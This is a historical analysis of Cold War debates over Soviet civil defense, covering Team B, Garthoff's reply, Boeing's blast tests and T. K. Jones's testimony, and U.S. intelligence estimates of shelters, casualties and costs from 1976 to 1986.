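Armed forces everywhere write about winning. Pipes (1986) opened *Team B*, a defense of the panel ten years on, with Caspar Weinberger's answer to a question about whether the United States expected to emerge victorious from a nuclear war. Weinberger replied that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. Pipes saw this as a sign that Washington had abandoned mutual assured destruction. The remark also shows that an official can talk about prevailing without revealing whether his government would ever start a war. Grechko's 1973 promise of victory likewise described what would happen if the imperialists unleashed a war.

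Team B sensibly trusted what Soviet leaders told their own people and discounted what they told Westerners, whom they had more reason to deceive. But it applied this rule unevenly. It took internal talk of victory as sincere, yet dismissed the idea that insecurity was a main motive of Soviet policy. Soviet manuals for domestic readers dwell on the danger of an American attack, and under Team B's rule those warnings should also count as sincere.

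The team wrote that the Soviets would be ready to strike first if war appeared imminent, and a frightened government with that plan is very dangerous. The team could therefore have answered that fear and aggression go together. But then the shelters could no longer be used to tell a government that wants a war from one that dreads it, which was most of what they were supposed to show.

The argument's weakest claim is that a government which accepted mutual deterrence would not build shelters. This is true only if Soviet leaders shared the American theory that protecting one's own cities threatens the other side. Kosygin had rejected that theory at Glassboro. A Soviet leader who did not believe the theory could still fear American retaliation, rely on his own missiles to deter an attack, and build shelters in case deterrence failed.

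### Garthoff's reply and the charge of mirror-imaging

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and intelligence analyst who had worked on the arms control talks, published the best-known reply in the journal *International Security* in 1978. He argued that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence by the late 1960s. He also distinguished between a political level of Soviet doctrine, which dealt with whether war could serve any purpose and how to prevent it, and a military level, which dealt with how to fight if war came. In his view, officers wrote about victory as part of planning how to fight, and their writings did not show that political leaders thought a nuclear war was worth fighting.

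Garthoff's sources included the General Staff's restricted journal *Military Thought*, so he was not relying only on speeches meant for foreigners. Pipes later wrote that the same journal dealt exclusively with how to win wars. Garthoff also thought doctrine was important. When he later chose CIA documents to represent the agency's Cold War work in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he included analyses of Soviet intentions and doctrine as well as weapons.

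Team B replied that such arguments rested on mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as one does. In its view, Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they assumed that Soviet leaders did too and treated Soviet statements to the contrary as rhetoric. The charge has some force on civil defense. The estimators had attributed to Soviet officials the view that civil defense was basically infeasible, which many American officials held. In November 1976 the agencies conceded that the Soviet program was more extensive and better developed than they had believed.

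The estimators had also been wrong about missiles, which gave them reason to be careful about discounting Soviet ambitions again. In the mid-1960s they did not believe that the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental forces, but by 1968 they were predicting that it would soon overtake the United States in land-based launchers.

Mirror-imaging can mislead in both directions, though. Team B assumed that Soviet leaders shared American views about the significance of shelters, even though it avoided making that assumption about nuclear war.

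The agencies' next broad estimate appeared just before Carter took office, and it comes close to showing what each side had right. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, George Bush told readers that the estimate was meant to help them understand the argument rather than resolve it. All the agencies agreed that Soviet doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, and that the Soviets had never accepted the concept of mutual assured destruction. They also agreed that the Soviets recognized mutual deterrence "as a present reality that will be very difficult to alter". These findings are compatible, because a leader can believe that retaliation would ruin his country, resent it, and look for a way out. The agencies disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought they could realistically find one.

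### The later defense of Team B

In his 1986 article, Pipes blamed the scientists who shaped American nuclear policy. He thought their training led them to expect one rational answer to the problem of nuclear weapons, and that their Soviet colleagues exploited this by privately telling them what they wanted to hear. When Americans asked about civil defense, he wrote, the Soviet scientists said it was directed against China. That explanation was convenient but not absurd, since the estimate that Bush circulated found that the break with China had severely heightened the Soviet sense of insecurity.

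Pipes also quoted Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, who had warned in 1975 that missiles with several warheads would make a preemptive strike advantageous for either side. The warning applied to both sides, so it is a good reason to worry about the missiles but little evidence of Soviet aims.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) reprints excerpts with an introduction that credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and warns that some of the old errors persist in American assessments. The excerpts leave out the civil defense pages, including the forecast about acceptable casualties. One can accept Team B's advice to read a rival in its own terms without accepting its conclusions about shelters, which have held up less well.

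The design of the Team B exercise limits what anyone can conclude from it. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the organizers chose members from critics who already believed that Soviet policy was more threatening than most people recognized, and asked them whether the data could reasonably support that view. This is a useful check on complacent analysts, but the same data can support a milder reading just as well, and nobody had asked the panel to compare the two. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, credited Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but faulted the organizers for drawing on only one segment of opinion.

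### What a text can show about belief

How much the talk of victory should have raised an analyst's suspicion of a planned attack depends on how often a cautious government would publish such talk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Soviet government planning an attack would publish it 95 percent of the time and a cautious one 90 percent of the time. An analyst who began by putting the chance of a planned attack at 10 percent would raise it to about 10.5 percent. If a cautious government would publish it only 30 percent of the time, the analyst would raise it to 26 percent. The 90 percent figure seems closer to the truth, because Soviet officers could hardly have told conscripts and factory workers that their preparations were pointless.

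Changes in the writings are more informative than phrases repeated every year. When the manual writers moved shelters ahead of evacuation, they showed that planners had become less confident of having several days' warning. The texts are also good evidence of what officials told people to do and how they divided the work. They are good evidence, too, that few Soviet officers had accepted the American idea that it was good to leave cities exposed to attack.

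The manuals and military writings are poor evidence of how many deaths Brezhnev expected or what he would have risked. Altunin ran civil defense and had reason to call it decisive whether or not the Politburo agreed. To learn what the leaders believed, analysts needed to know what the leaders told one another about casualties, which Soviet officers did not discuss openly until much later.

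## Blast tests and casualty calculations

Team B had mostly assumed that Soviet civil defense would work. Boeing had been studying the question since 1975. On November 17, 1976, T. K. Jones told a congressional committee that the protective measures in Soviet manuals worked. He said the Soviet Union could recover from a nuclear war in 2 to 4 years, while the United States would need about 12. Jones, who later held a senior Pentagon post, had spent three years on the American arms control delegation. He told the committee that during those years he had believed there was no defense against nuclear war. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) contains his testimony, Boeing's report and his written answers to 31 further questions. The written answers are the most useful part because he had to state his assumptions in them.

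### Burying the machines

Boeing gave John Potter, who ran its airplane factories, the manuals that a Soviet plant director would have had. It also gave him a book by A. A. Gromov, the director of a Moscow ball bearing plant, about protecting that plant. Potter followed the instructions step by step to draw up a plan for Boeing's machine shop at Auburn, Washington, one of the largest in the world.

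Overpressure, the air pressure above normal that a blast wave causes, seriously damages a typical industrial building at 2 to 5 pounds per square inch (psi) and destroys it at about 10. A machine in the open might survive higher pressure, but indoors the falling roof wrecks it. Potter's team first designed steel canopies to stand over the machines. Light ones failed above about 10 psi. Heavier ones needed massive foundations to keep the blast from overturning them, which set a practical limit of 40 psi. The team then turned to the cheapest method in the Soviet literature, packing the machine in sandbags or earth, and judged that this would protect it up to about 80 psi.

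Above 80 psi, the jolt through the ground damages even a massive machine. Boeing's solution was to pack crushable material, such as plastic foam or metal chips from milling, around the machine and pile soil on top. The chips cushion the machine and support the soil while it forms a natural bridge, which transfers the force of the blast to the ground on either side. Tunnel builders call this effect earth arching.

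In one of the first tests, someone drove the wheel of a pickup truck onto a mound of soil covering a shoebox packed in chips. The box was dented but not flattened. In August 1976, Boeing exposed chain hoists, vacuum pumps, adding machines and gallon cans to a 5-ton explosion at Holloman Air Force Base, at pressures from 20 to 300 psi. The hoists and pumps were undamaged, and the adding machines still worked after exposure to 300 psi, though some parts had loosened.

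In October the engineers buried larger machines near an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT at the White Sands missile range. The blast dented the lamp of a large grinder at 200 psi. A minibike at 600 psi, close to the edge of the crater, started after about five minutes of cranking, and someone rode it away. The blast crushed aluminum tubing next to the minibike, where the soil was too thin to form an arch. It also crushed an adding machine that had only earth around it, but left one packed in chips unharmed.

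The tests are good evidence that a machine packed in chips and deep soil can survive a blast that would flatten the factory around it. They are weaker evidence about Soviet factories, because the chips were Boeing's improvement on the Soviet method. Jones argued that earth alone would be enough for Soviet plants, since most American warheads were small. But when he calculated Soviet recovery, he assumed that 15 percent of the machinery was protected against 200 to 300 psi. Boeing estimated that earth alone could not provide that much protection.

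The explosions were also small. A blast's duration grows with the cube root of its yield, so at the same peak pressure the blast from a one-megaton weapon lasts more than 12 times as long as that from 500 tons of TNT. Jones's statement that a protected machine could survive 2,000 feet from a one-megaton explosion therefore depended on calculation as well as the tests.

In one written answer, he estimated how many American warheads it would take to destroy 90 percent of the machinery in a medium-sized factory area. If the machines were unprotected, one submarine warhead of the type then in service was enough. Earth cover raised the number to 5, and chips with deep soil raised it to 22. Hardening made much less difference against bombs dropped by a bomber over the target. One bomb was enough whether the machines were bare or under earth, and chips raised the number only to 3.

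### From a surviving grinder to a working economy

A grinder that survives is useless until workers dig it out and supply it with power and steel. To see whether this was possible, Boeing studied the whole Seattle-Tacoma-Everett area, assuming it took its share of a full Soviet attack and got no outside help. The company estimated that some production could restart in 4 to 12 weeks and reach half of existing maximum capacity in about a year. Workers would do by hand what machines had done, for example brushing on paint where the tanks for corrosion treatment had not survived.

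Electric power looked manageable. The engineers found emergency sources in ferries, locomotives and mothballed ships, and thought an attack on every American power plant would still leave 20 to 30 percent of capacity intact. Fuel was a bigger problem because every oil and fuel depot in the area stood beside a primary target. The estimate held only if someone moved or buried the stocks before the war.

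Soviet industry also depended on fuel, power and transport. Jones told the committee that a detailed study of Soviet transportation had found no way to attack it that would delay recovery. Weinstein (1983) doubted this in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*. He pointed out that six rail transshipment points loaded 80 percent of the country's empty freight cars, and he asked how factories would run if those points, the power lines and the stocks of raw materials were gone. His question is fair, but he did not calculate how long repairs would take.

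Jones also cited Hiroshima, where bridges into the center were open the day after the bombing and trains ran the day after that. Senator William Proxmire, who was presiding, objected that Hiroshima had been hit by only one small bomb. Jones conceded that much of the surrounding economy had survived, and said he had relied instead on a model of the entire Soviet economy.

The estimates of 2 to 4 years for Soviet recovery and 12 for American recovery differ mostly because of evacuation rather than buried machines. Boeing's review of earlier studies found that losing half the work force delays recovery three times as long as losing half the factories and equipment. If half the workers died and every factory survived, recovery would still take at least 8 or 9 years. Jones assumed that the Soviet Union would have evacuated its cities and would lose 2 to 4 percent of its people, while the United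 States would not have evacuated and would lose about half. If the Soviet evacuation had failed, the same reasoning would have given the Soviet Union a very long recovery too.

Jones was less certain about how long it would take to prepare the factories. He thought they could bury their machinery in three days if most plants had plans, materials and trained crews, but would need four to six weeks if preparations went no further than the exercises described in the Soviet press. He acknowledged that the preparations were hard to detect. According to the National Security Council summary from about 1978, the Soviets were hardening and dispersing industry slowly or, in some cases, not at all. Jones had hoped to settle the matter by pointing to new Soviet plants with widely spaced buildings, but he said hardening would become unnecessary only if these examples became the general pattern.

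Proxmire's first objection was that Jones seemed to imagine a single attack, and he asked what would happen if attacks came every week for months. In his written answer to the Joint Committee on Defense Production, Jones confirmed that he had assumed one full-scale strike and agreed that repeated strikes over many months or a few years could probably prevent industrial recovery. He added that the United States had no forces, command posts or reconnaissance able to last that long in a nuclear war. He may have been right in 1976, but if so, Soviet recovery depended on both Soviet preparations and an American weakness that the United States could try to correct.

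### Counting the dead

Evacuation saves lives by spreading people out. Suppose a million people live within 5 miles of a city's center, an area of about 79 square miles. The density is nearly 13,000 people per square mile. If they spread out evenly over a circle with a radius of 30 miles, the area is 36 times as large and the density falls to about 350 people per square mile. A warhead that kills everyone across 2.5 square miles would kill about 32,000 people in the full city and fewer than 900 after the evacuation.

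Jones used the same reasoning when the committee asked what 2,500 submarine warheads could do to the evacuated populations of eleven large Soviet cities:

deaths = warheads × area in which each one kills × people per square mile

He assumed that 29 million people, including the rural residents already there, would be spread over the land within an average of 67 miles of the cities, or about 190 to the square mile. Each warhead would kill people in simple dug shelters over an area of 2.5 square miles. That gives 475 deaths per warhead and about 1.2 million in all, or 4 percent of the people at risk.

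Several of his national assumptions favored the American side. He assumed that every missile submarine able to sail would be at sea and would survive, that the Soviets would fire no more than one warhead at each American missile silo, and that the United States would fire all its remaining weapons at industry or evacuees. He counted as dead anyone who received more than 200 rads of radiation, although most analysts used 450 rads, a dose that kills about half of those exposed. His figures cover deaths from blast, heat and radiation, including the lifetime effects of fallout. They leave out hunger, because he expected evacuees in farming areas to have enough food.

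On these assumptions, he estimated that 70 to 105 million Soviet citizens, or 27 to 41 percent of the population, would die if nobody evacuated or took shelter. If people stayed in the cities but used shelters, 50 to 85 million would die. After a full evacuation with dug shelters, about 2 percent of the population, or 5 million people, would die. An American attack designed to spread as much fallout as possible over the evacuees would raise the toll to 3 or 4 percent, but would do only about half as much damage to industry.

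The low figures depend on how evenly people spread out and whether they dig shelters. In the eleven-city example, the 2,500 warheads cover about 4 percent of the evacuation area. But Soviet plans sent people to villages and collective farms. If evacuees and local residents crowded into a tenth of the land and American planners targeted that tenth, the same warheads could cover about 40 percent of it and kill nearly 12 million people. Boeing also calculated that the surviving American arsenal could kill unprotected people in at most 3 percent of Soviet territory, and people in foxhole-type shelters in only a third of 1 percent. An error in either assumption could make the number of deaths about ten times as large.

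### Why other analysts expected more deaths

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published its reply in December 1978. The following year, the Office of Technology Assessment compared that study with others from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's figures differ less from Boeing's than the public argument suggested.

| Soviet population | Boeing's estimate of deaths | Estimates in the 1979 review |
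|---|---|---|
| Still in the cities | 50 to 105 million | 50 to 100 million |
| Evacuated, weapons aimed at industry | about 5 million | 23 to 34 million |
| Evacuated, weapons aimed at people | 8 to 10 million | about 55 million or more |

The casualty estimates are nearly the same for a population that stayed in the cities but differ for one that evacuated. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed differences among the government studies to the alert status of American forces, how the weapons were aimed and detonated, the protection that shelters gave, the population data, and the evacuation scheme.

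Assumptions about evacuation alone could account for much of the gap. Jones assumed that the Soviets would leave behind no more people than the city shelters could hold. His figures imply an urban population of a little under 140 million, and perhaps half to three quarters of them die in his estimate without evacuation or shelters. If one in five failed to get out, about 28 million people would still be in the cities, and 14 to 21 million of them might die. By this rough calculation, the added deaths would bring Boeing's 5 million close to the arms control agency's range. Weinstein gave reasons to expect that some people would be left behind. The Soviet Union had never practiced evacuating an entire large city, most of its railways had a single track, and the plans required some 17 million people to walk 30 miles.

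Shelter quality matters most when weapons explode at ground level. A warhead detonated high in the air spreads its blast widely but produces little local fallout, while a ground burst throws up earth that comes down as radioactive dust over a much larger area. Jones assumed that a dug shelter would cut the radiation dose to 1/200 of the dose outside. He considered this cautious because his calculations gave 1/1,000. A person inside would receive 50 rads if the dose outside was 10,000. If the shelter cut the dose only to 1/40, the person would receive 250 rads, and Jones would have counted a death. Protection also depends on people being able to stay inside, which the Oak Ridge heat calculations put in doubt.

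Estimates of American deaths can vary greatly with the share of weapons assumed to burst on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a 1977 Pentagon estimate that a large Soviet attack would kill 155 to 165 million Americans with no civil defense measures and every weapon bursting on the ground. A year later, the Pentagon's civil defense agency estimated 122 million deaths from a similar attack with half the weapons bursting on the ground.

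American planners could also respond to Soviet preparations by aiming differently. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the arms control agency found that blast shelters could cut Soviet deaths to 80 percent of the unsheltered number, but that the United States could offset this by aiming more weapons at the cities. Weinstein reports that the agency accepted that sandbags and bracing would help machines at the edges of a blast. Closer in, the agency argued, the United States could overcome hardening by detonating its warheads lower, which would only slightly reduce the area where buildings collapsed. The agency estimated that destroying 70 percent of Soviet industry would take at most 1,300 warheads.

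The highest estimates should be read as cautiously as Boeing's lowest ones. The United States could have caused the estimated 55 million deaths by deliberately bombarding evacuees, but this would have used up warheads meant for factories and military targets, and declared American policy was not to target the Soviet population as such. The middle estimate, 23 to 34 million, seems the most useful because it depends on neither a nearly perfect Soviet evacuation nor an American attack meant mainly to kill evacuees. It also supports part of Jones's case, since even by the arms control agency's figures, evacuation would save tens of millions of lives. The number of dead would still exceed the figure of about 20 million that Jones gave for Soviet losses in the Second World War.

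### Three days' notice

Proxmire asked why the United States would give the Soviets three days to empty their cities. Jones replied that the United States would know about an evacuation almost immediately, by at least three or four methods, but could do very little to stop it. He said that attacking the evacuees on the roads would be suicidal, because the Soviet Union would retaliate against American cities. The United States could use the time to send submarines to sea and disperse its bombers, but he had already included those steps in his estimates.

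Later in the hearing, Jones said that the Soviets "would not dare" attack without evacuating first, so the United States could count on about three days' warning. If he was right, Soviet leaders could not both surprise the United States and protect their own people. A surprise attack might catch American bombers on their runways and submarines in port, but it would leave Soviet civilians in the cities, where Boeing estimated that at least 50 million would die. If the Soviets evacuated first, they would face American forces at their most dangerous. Evacuation, the part of the program that saved the most lives, would also have been the clearest warning of an attack, so Americans had some reason to feel safer while Soviet cities remained full.

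Jones did not think warning solved the problem because, like Nitze, he worried less about a war than about a crisis in which the United States gave way. With Soviet cities empty, both governments would know that a war would kill perhaps 5 to 10 million Soviet citizens and more than 100 million Americans. He thought American leaders would then be in a worse position than Soviet leaders were in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was stronger and the Soviets backed down. Representative Parren Mitchell asked whether the two sides would be at a standoff if Americans could evacuate too. Jones agreed and said a standoff was better than having to give in, which was why he wanted American evacuation plans.

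The argument requires only that Soviet leaders be more willing than the president to let the crisis continue, even if they did not want war and were not certain that their shelters would work. But they would be staking their country on an evacuation that nobody had tried on that scale. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Moscow might hold back because evacuating could make an American attack more likely, catch people in the open if an attack was close, and badly disrupt the economy if it went on for long. Having essential workers commute in shifts would reduce the disruption but put them back in the target areas. A president who kept American forces on alert and waited would therefore have some bargaining power as well.

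Jones had to judge what losses Soviet leaders would accept. In his written answers he called 5 to 11 million deaths "clearly a tolerable level" and, like Pipes, pointed to the country's earlier losses. Skeptics replied, according to Weinstein, that the deaths of the Second World War came over several years, while a nuclear war that the Soviets themselves started would kill as many people in hours or days. The history shows that the Soviet state could survive enormous losses, but it is much weaker evidence that Brezhnev would risk them over a dispute he could settle some other way.

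Jones was more careful about Soviet intentions than many who quoted him. When the committee asked whether he had estimated the probability that the Soviet Union meant to start a nuclear war, he answered that there was no credible way to do so, and that American security should not depend on hoping the Soviets had no hostile intentions. Boeing's report noted that Sweden and Switzerland had extensive civil defenses that threatened neither superpower, because those countries lacked the weapons to do either one serious damage. Jones thought the danger came from the combination of Soviet civil defense and growing Soviet missile forces.

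Proxmire suggested putting civil defense on the arms control agenda. Jones thought the Soviets would refuse and also saw a technical obstacle. An illegal missile defense would take years to build because of its large radars, but a country would need only three days to break an agreement not to evacuate.

The senator also told Jones that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had said in an August briefing that the evidence on Soviet civil defense was not yet in. Jones replied that there were two views inside the administration, and he advised the committee to examine the intelligence itself instead of taking anyone's word for it, including his own.

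## What American intelligence counted, 1976 to 1986

The intelligence that Jones told the committee to examine was still limited. In the month he testified, the American agencies finished a six-month survey of their intelligence on Soviet civil defense and called it more a status report than a comprehensive estimate. Over the next ten years they counted shelters, staff and bunkers in much more detail but did not settle the program's purpose.

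### The survey of November 1976

In the 1976 memorandum, the CIA and the other agencies estimated that Soviet civil defense had at least 50,000 full-time staff, including at least 60 generals, and probably tens of millions of part-time members. The Air Force's intelligence chief disputed even the head count and wanted to add 15,000 people who ran the communications.

Bunkers and other large concrete structures are easy to detect by satellite, so the agencies knew most about those. They had very little information on whether factories used the other methods in the manuals, including those Boeing tested. Soviet planners had spent 15 years building plants in new regions, but heavy industry remained concentrated in large cities, and the agencies judged that the new plants had not made industry significantly less vulnerable.

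The agencies also studied evacuation plans for 12 cities. They thought that under the most favorable conditions the Soviets could evacuate nonessential people and improvise shelters for them in less than a week. Supplies would probably last the survivors for weeks and perhaps months, though distributing supplies would be harder than finding them. The agencies had no evidence that anyone was stocking the evacuation areas in advance.

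The empty evacuation areas are one of the few observations in the memorandum that bear on timing, because a government that had chosen a year for war would have had good reason to store food there. The agencies also found no crash effort and no sign that the preparations were "peaking toward any particular target date". These findings are evidence against a scheduled war, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that the Soviet government wanted to be able to fight whenever a crisis came. The agencies conceded that more threatening interpretations were possible.

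The State Department's intelligence bureau saw the Soviet civil defense program as a prudent hedge. It thought the program would not materially increase Soviet willingness to risk a nuclear exchange or weaken the deterrent effect of American forces. It also believed the program's scope did not indicate that the Soviets sought more than rough strategic equivalence with the United States.

The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force saw Soviet civil defense as preparation to fight and survive a nuclear war, and they expected it to have a "definite and increasing impact" on the strategic balance. They were convinced that the Soviets intended it to reduce what the American nuclear war plan could accomplish. They also predicted that Moscow would use its ability to survive a war to manipulate decisions in the Third World and NATO.

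The two dissents do not dispute each other's facts. The State Department was mainly predicting how much risk Soviet leaders would take. Its inference from the program's scope was weak, because what a government has built so far does not show how much more it plans to build. The service chiefs treated an effect of any working shelter program as proof of the Soviet program's purpose. Their forecast about NATO and the Third World was more useful, because later crises could have proved it wrong.

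### Looking harder

Within weeks the agencies had a plan to fill the gaps. In *Soviet Civil Defense Collection and Production Strategy*, Lehman (1976) told the Director of Central Intelligence that the plan would produce a comprehensive assessment by late 1977. By October 1977 the draft was about 350 pages long, and the estimate of full-time civil defense staff had risen from at least 50,000 to about 117,000.

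Most of that jump probably came from a year of closer study, though on its own it could look like a mobilization. The first figure had been a minimum, and the agencies dated the program's acceleration to the late 1960s.

According to the summary that Huntington sent to Brzezinski, the Soviets had space in command posts for about 110,000 leaders, which covered virtually the whole leadership at every level. Shelters could hold at least 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. If building continued as planned, the agencies expected this to reach 15 to 30 percent by 1985. Everybody else would have to leave the cities, so the casualty estimates depended heavily on warning. The agencies modeled an American attack with 2,200 weapons on economic targets:

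| Soviet time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50 to 70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | over 50 million | over 100 million |
| 2 to 3 days | 15 to 20 million | 50 million |
| More than 7 days | 5 to 10 million | 20 million |

With a full week to evacuate, the agencies' estimate of deaths was close to Boeing's 5 million. Jones's most startling number was therefore more plausible than his critics suggested, if one accepted a complete evacuation and this particular attack. In its review from about 1978, the National Security Council assumed that 80 percent of city residents got out and estimated 23 to 50 million immediate deaths. The two American estimates were written about a year apart and differ by a factor of about five. Nothing the Soviets built in that year could explain the difference, so it must come from the assumptions.

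The agencies also judged that Soviet leaders viewed their civil defense favorably and almost certainly expected it to improve the country's chances of survival. But they thought the leaders could not be confident of how much protection it would give, so it would not "embolden" them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. The State Department was even less concerned. The agencies' conclusion is plausible, but leaders sometimes gamble on things they are unsure about, and the agencies offered no direct evidence of what the Politburo thought.

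### The figures become public

The CIA first tried to publish a short paper on Soviet civil defense in the spring of 1977. Murphy (1977), in *Release of "The Soviet Civil Defense Program" as Unclassified*, reported that the State Department wanted to wait until Vance had finished his trip to Moscow. Agency representatives also objected to the shelter statistics, which were extrapolations that they thought people could misuse, and cut all but one. In April the State Department's intelligence bureau was trying to get Vance to block publication altogether.

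The CIA's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) records that the following January officials again considered whether to release an unclassified account. Those in favor argued that an official account with its caveats intact might lessen the effect of selective leaks from the secret one. Those against feared that the press would pick out two figures, $2 billion a year and 20 million casualties. The staff had already reworded sentences that could be quoted out of context. The head of the CIA's analytical branch advised against release because an arms treaty was in prospect and people might think the agency was trying to influence policy.

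The CIA released an 18-page study that July, which the Office of Technology Assessment summarized in a review reproduced by the Atomic Archive. The CIA estimated that shelters could hold the 110,000 leaders, 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers, and 12 to 24 percent of the work force at key economic installations. In the worst case, an attack would kill or injure well over 100 million people. A few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut that by more than half, and a week could reduce casualties to the "low tens of millions". The CIA also described bureaucratic problems, public apathy and little protection for factories.

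Huntington had expected both the alarmed and the relaxed to use the findings, and Weinstein describes how they did. The alarmed argued that a leadership in bunkers could run a long war and outlast the United States, and that American planners would have to find the shelters and use a disproportionate share of their most accurate warheads on them. They could also say the factory shelters had room for 24 to 48 percent of *essential* workers, which was the same space measured against a smaller number of people. Skeptics replied that the CIA had assumed only half a square meter to one square meter per person, too little for a long stay. They also cited the agency's finding that nothing the Soviets did could prevent massive industrial damage.

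The CIA's most quoted phrase, "low tens of millions," referred to casualties, which include the injured. In 1983, Weinstein reported the worry that Soviet civil defense might hold fatalities to that level. The CIA's classified estimate of deaths after a week's preparation was 5 to 10 million, so a skeptic who quoted the phrase as a number of deaths made the program look less effective than the CIA thought it was.

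Comparisons of Soviet and American deaths made Soviet civil defense look more effective than it was. In most scenarios, twice as many Americans as Soviets would die, and alarmed writers attributed this to civil defense. The National Security Council's analysts found that the difference in survival rates came mainly from the explosive power that each side was assumed to deliver. More Americans would die even if both countries evacuated their cities.

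Inside the government, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was the most isolated critic. In *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, Huntington told Brzezinski that the other agencies, with the possible exception of the State Department, generally accepted the White House review's conclusions, while the arms control agency "dissents vigorously from almost everything". The departments responsible for negotiating with Moscow doubted the program's importance, and the armed services stressed it. This pattern suggests that each agency's job affected how it interpreted the counts, though it does not show which of them was right.

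### The update of February 1986

The agencies updated their assessment in 1981, studied the protection of Soviet leaders in 1983, and revised the entire assessment in February 1986. By then the CIA estimated that Soviet shelters could hold 11.2 percent of the urban population. The share was 16.9 percent in cities of more than a million people and about half that in small ones. Most of the shelters were at workplaces.

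The 1977 forecast that the sheltered share would be 15 to 30 percent by 1985 had not come true. Better methods may explain some of the difference, but the share was also nearly flat because shelter building only slightly outpaced population growth. The agencies expected it to be 11.5 percent in 1994. Gouré's estimate had been about five times as high as the new count. The Soviets still depended on evacuation to protect most of the population, and it might involve 92 million people from as many as 331 cities.

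Shelter construction and the activity of military civil defense units increased markedly in the late 1960s and early 1970s and leveled off in the mid-1970s, so American alarm peaked at about the time the growth ended. The agencies saw no new initiative after relations with the United States deteriorated in 1980, although they warned that limited reporting might have hidden one. A government planning to start a war would have had reason to speed up in those years, as would one that expected an attack. The steady pace doesn't fit either case very well and looks more like a large bureaucracy working through a long-standing plan. The agencies described it in similar terms and thought the Soviets had chosen an economically realistic level of effort.

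Of all the findings, the leadership bunkers most supported the alarmed reading. Over 35 years the Soviets had built an enormous system of complexes deep under Moscow, connected by public and special subway lines. Several other major cities had deep facilities too. The agencies estimated that the Soviets had more than 1,000 leadership sites outside the cities, about 275 of them vital to fighting a war.

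The number of officials to protect had also risen, from 110,000 to 179,000. But the new total, which the CIA and other agencies derived in tables in the 1983 memorandum, includes 60,000 civil defense staff. Without them the figure is 119,000, so most of the apparent growth may have come from a wider definition.

In 1983 the agencies judged that Soviet confidence in fighting a global conflict probably depended critically on whether the leadership would survive. The bunkers at Sharapovo and Chekhov, near Moscow, were so deep that they were difficult to target, but American weapons could destroy most of the other sites if planners knew their locations. A government that can still give orders after an attack can fight a long war, but it can also retaliate. Deterrence requires the ability to retaliate, so a Soviet leader who wanted only to deter the United States would also have wanted bunkers.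 The Moscow system dates from about 1950, when the Soviet Union had little ability to strike American territory, so it cannot have started as part of a plan to win a missile exchange, though later leaders may have given it that role.

The casualty model had changed as well. The agencies now estimated at least 162 million immediate casualties if the Soviets had little or no civil defense, and at least 30 million if they fully evacuated and sheltered their people and then struck first. These figures covered blast, radiation and about six weeks of fallout, but not secondary damage, food shortages or disease. The agencies did not try to judge whether the country could recover in the longer term, because of uncertainties about climate and biology.

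Both figures are higher than the 120 million and 20 million of 1977. Some of the increase may come from the new model, but the agencies also expected casualties to be higher in 1992 than in 1984, because weapons the United States was acquiring anyway would more than offset the small gains in Soviet shelter.

Most of the agencies held that Soviet leaders saw their civil defense program as an advantage over the United States. As evidence, they cited continued spending on it while budgets were tight, and domestic publications that stressed preparedness even as Soviet officials played the program down to Westerners. They added that many other military and political factors would matter in a crisis, and that the Soviets were probably no more confident of carrying out their plans than they had been in 1981. The State Department saw no sign that Soviet leaders expected the program to make more than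 a marginal contribution, or that they expected a satisfactory outcome in a war.

These positions are closer than they appear, because an advantage over a country with almost no civil defense can be real and still marginal. The disagreement was also about Soviet perceptions, where the evidence was weakest. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, a national estimate from the mid-1980s, the agencies wrote that they generally did not know how the Soviets would evaluate their own capabilities. The majority was inferring Soviet leaders' beliefs from their civil defense activity, but steady activity shows only that the leaders thought the program was worth the resources it took.

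### What the dollar figures measured

The figures Americans quoted make it hard to tell how much the Soviets spent on civil defense. In 1977, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had spent about 400 million rubles on it in 1976, and that the same program would cost the United States about $2 billion. For 1984, they estimated 470 million rubles and $4.5 billion. The estimate therefore rose by less than a fifth in rubles but more than doubled in dollars.

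Analysts calculate the dollar figure by estimating what the United States would pay for the people, buildings and equipment in the Soviet program. Personnel made up about three quarters of the total in both years. Dividing that share by the number of full-time staff gives about $13,000 per person in the first estimate and about $23,000 in the second. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from higher American pay. Much of the rest comes from a staff count that had grown from 117,000 to 150,000, perhaps partly because of better information. Neither higher American pay nor better information would mean that the Soviet population was better protected.

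The method also exaggerates the size of any program that uses cheap labor. In an invented example, a Soviet program has 100 workers and 10 machines, and an American one has 20 workers and 30 machines. A worker and a machine each cost $20,000 in the United States. In the Soviet Union, a worker costs 2,000 rubles and a machine costs 10,000.

| | Soviet program | American program | Soviet size relative to American |
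|---|---|---|---|
| At American prices | $2.2 million | $1 million | 2.2 times |
| At Soviet prices | 300,000 rubles | 340,000 rubles | 0.9 times |

Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. The Soviet program looks more than twice as large in dollars and slightly smaller in rubles, because each country uses more of what it can buy cheaply. The real Soviet program was larger by any measure, so the method exaggerated an existing gap.

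The annual figures covered only staff pay, the operation of military civil defense units, those units' facilities, and blast shelters in cities. In 1983 the agencies estimated that relocation sites for leaders alone had cost 8 to 16 billion rubles since the 1950s, or $28 to $56 billion at American prices. They had identified sites worth only about 1.5 billion rubles and reached the higher totals by assuming that each leadership body had one or two sites, so at least four fifths of the ruble estimate was inferred.

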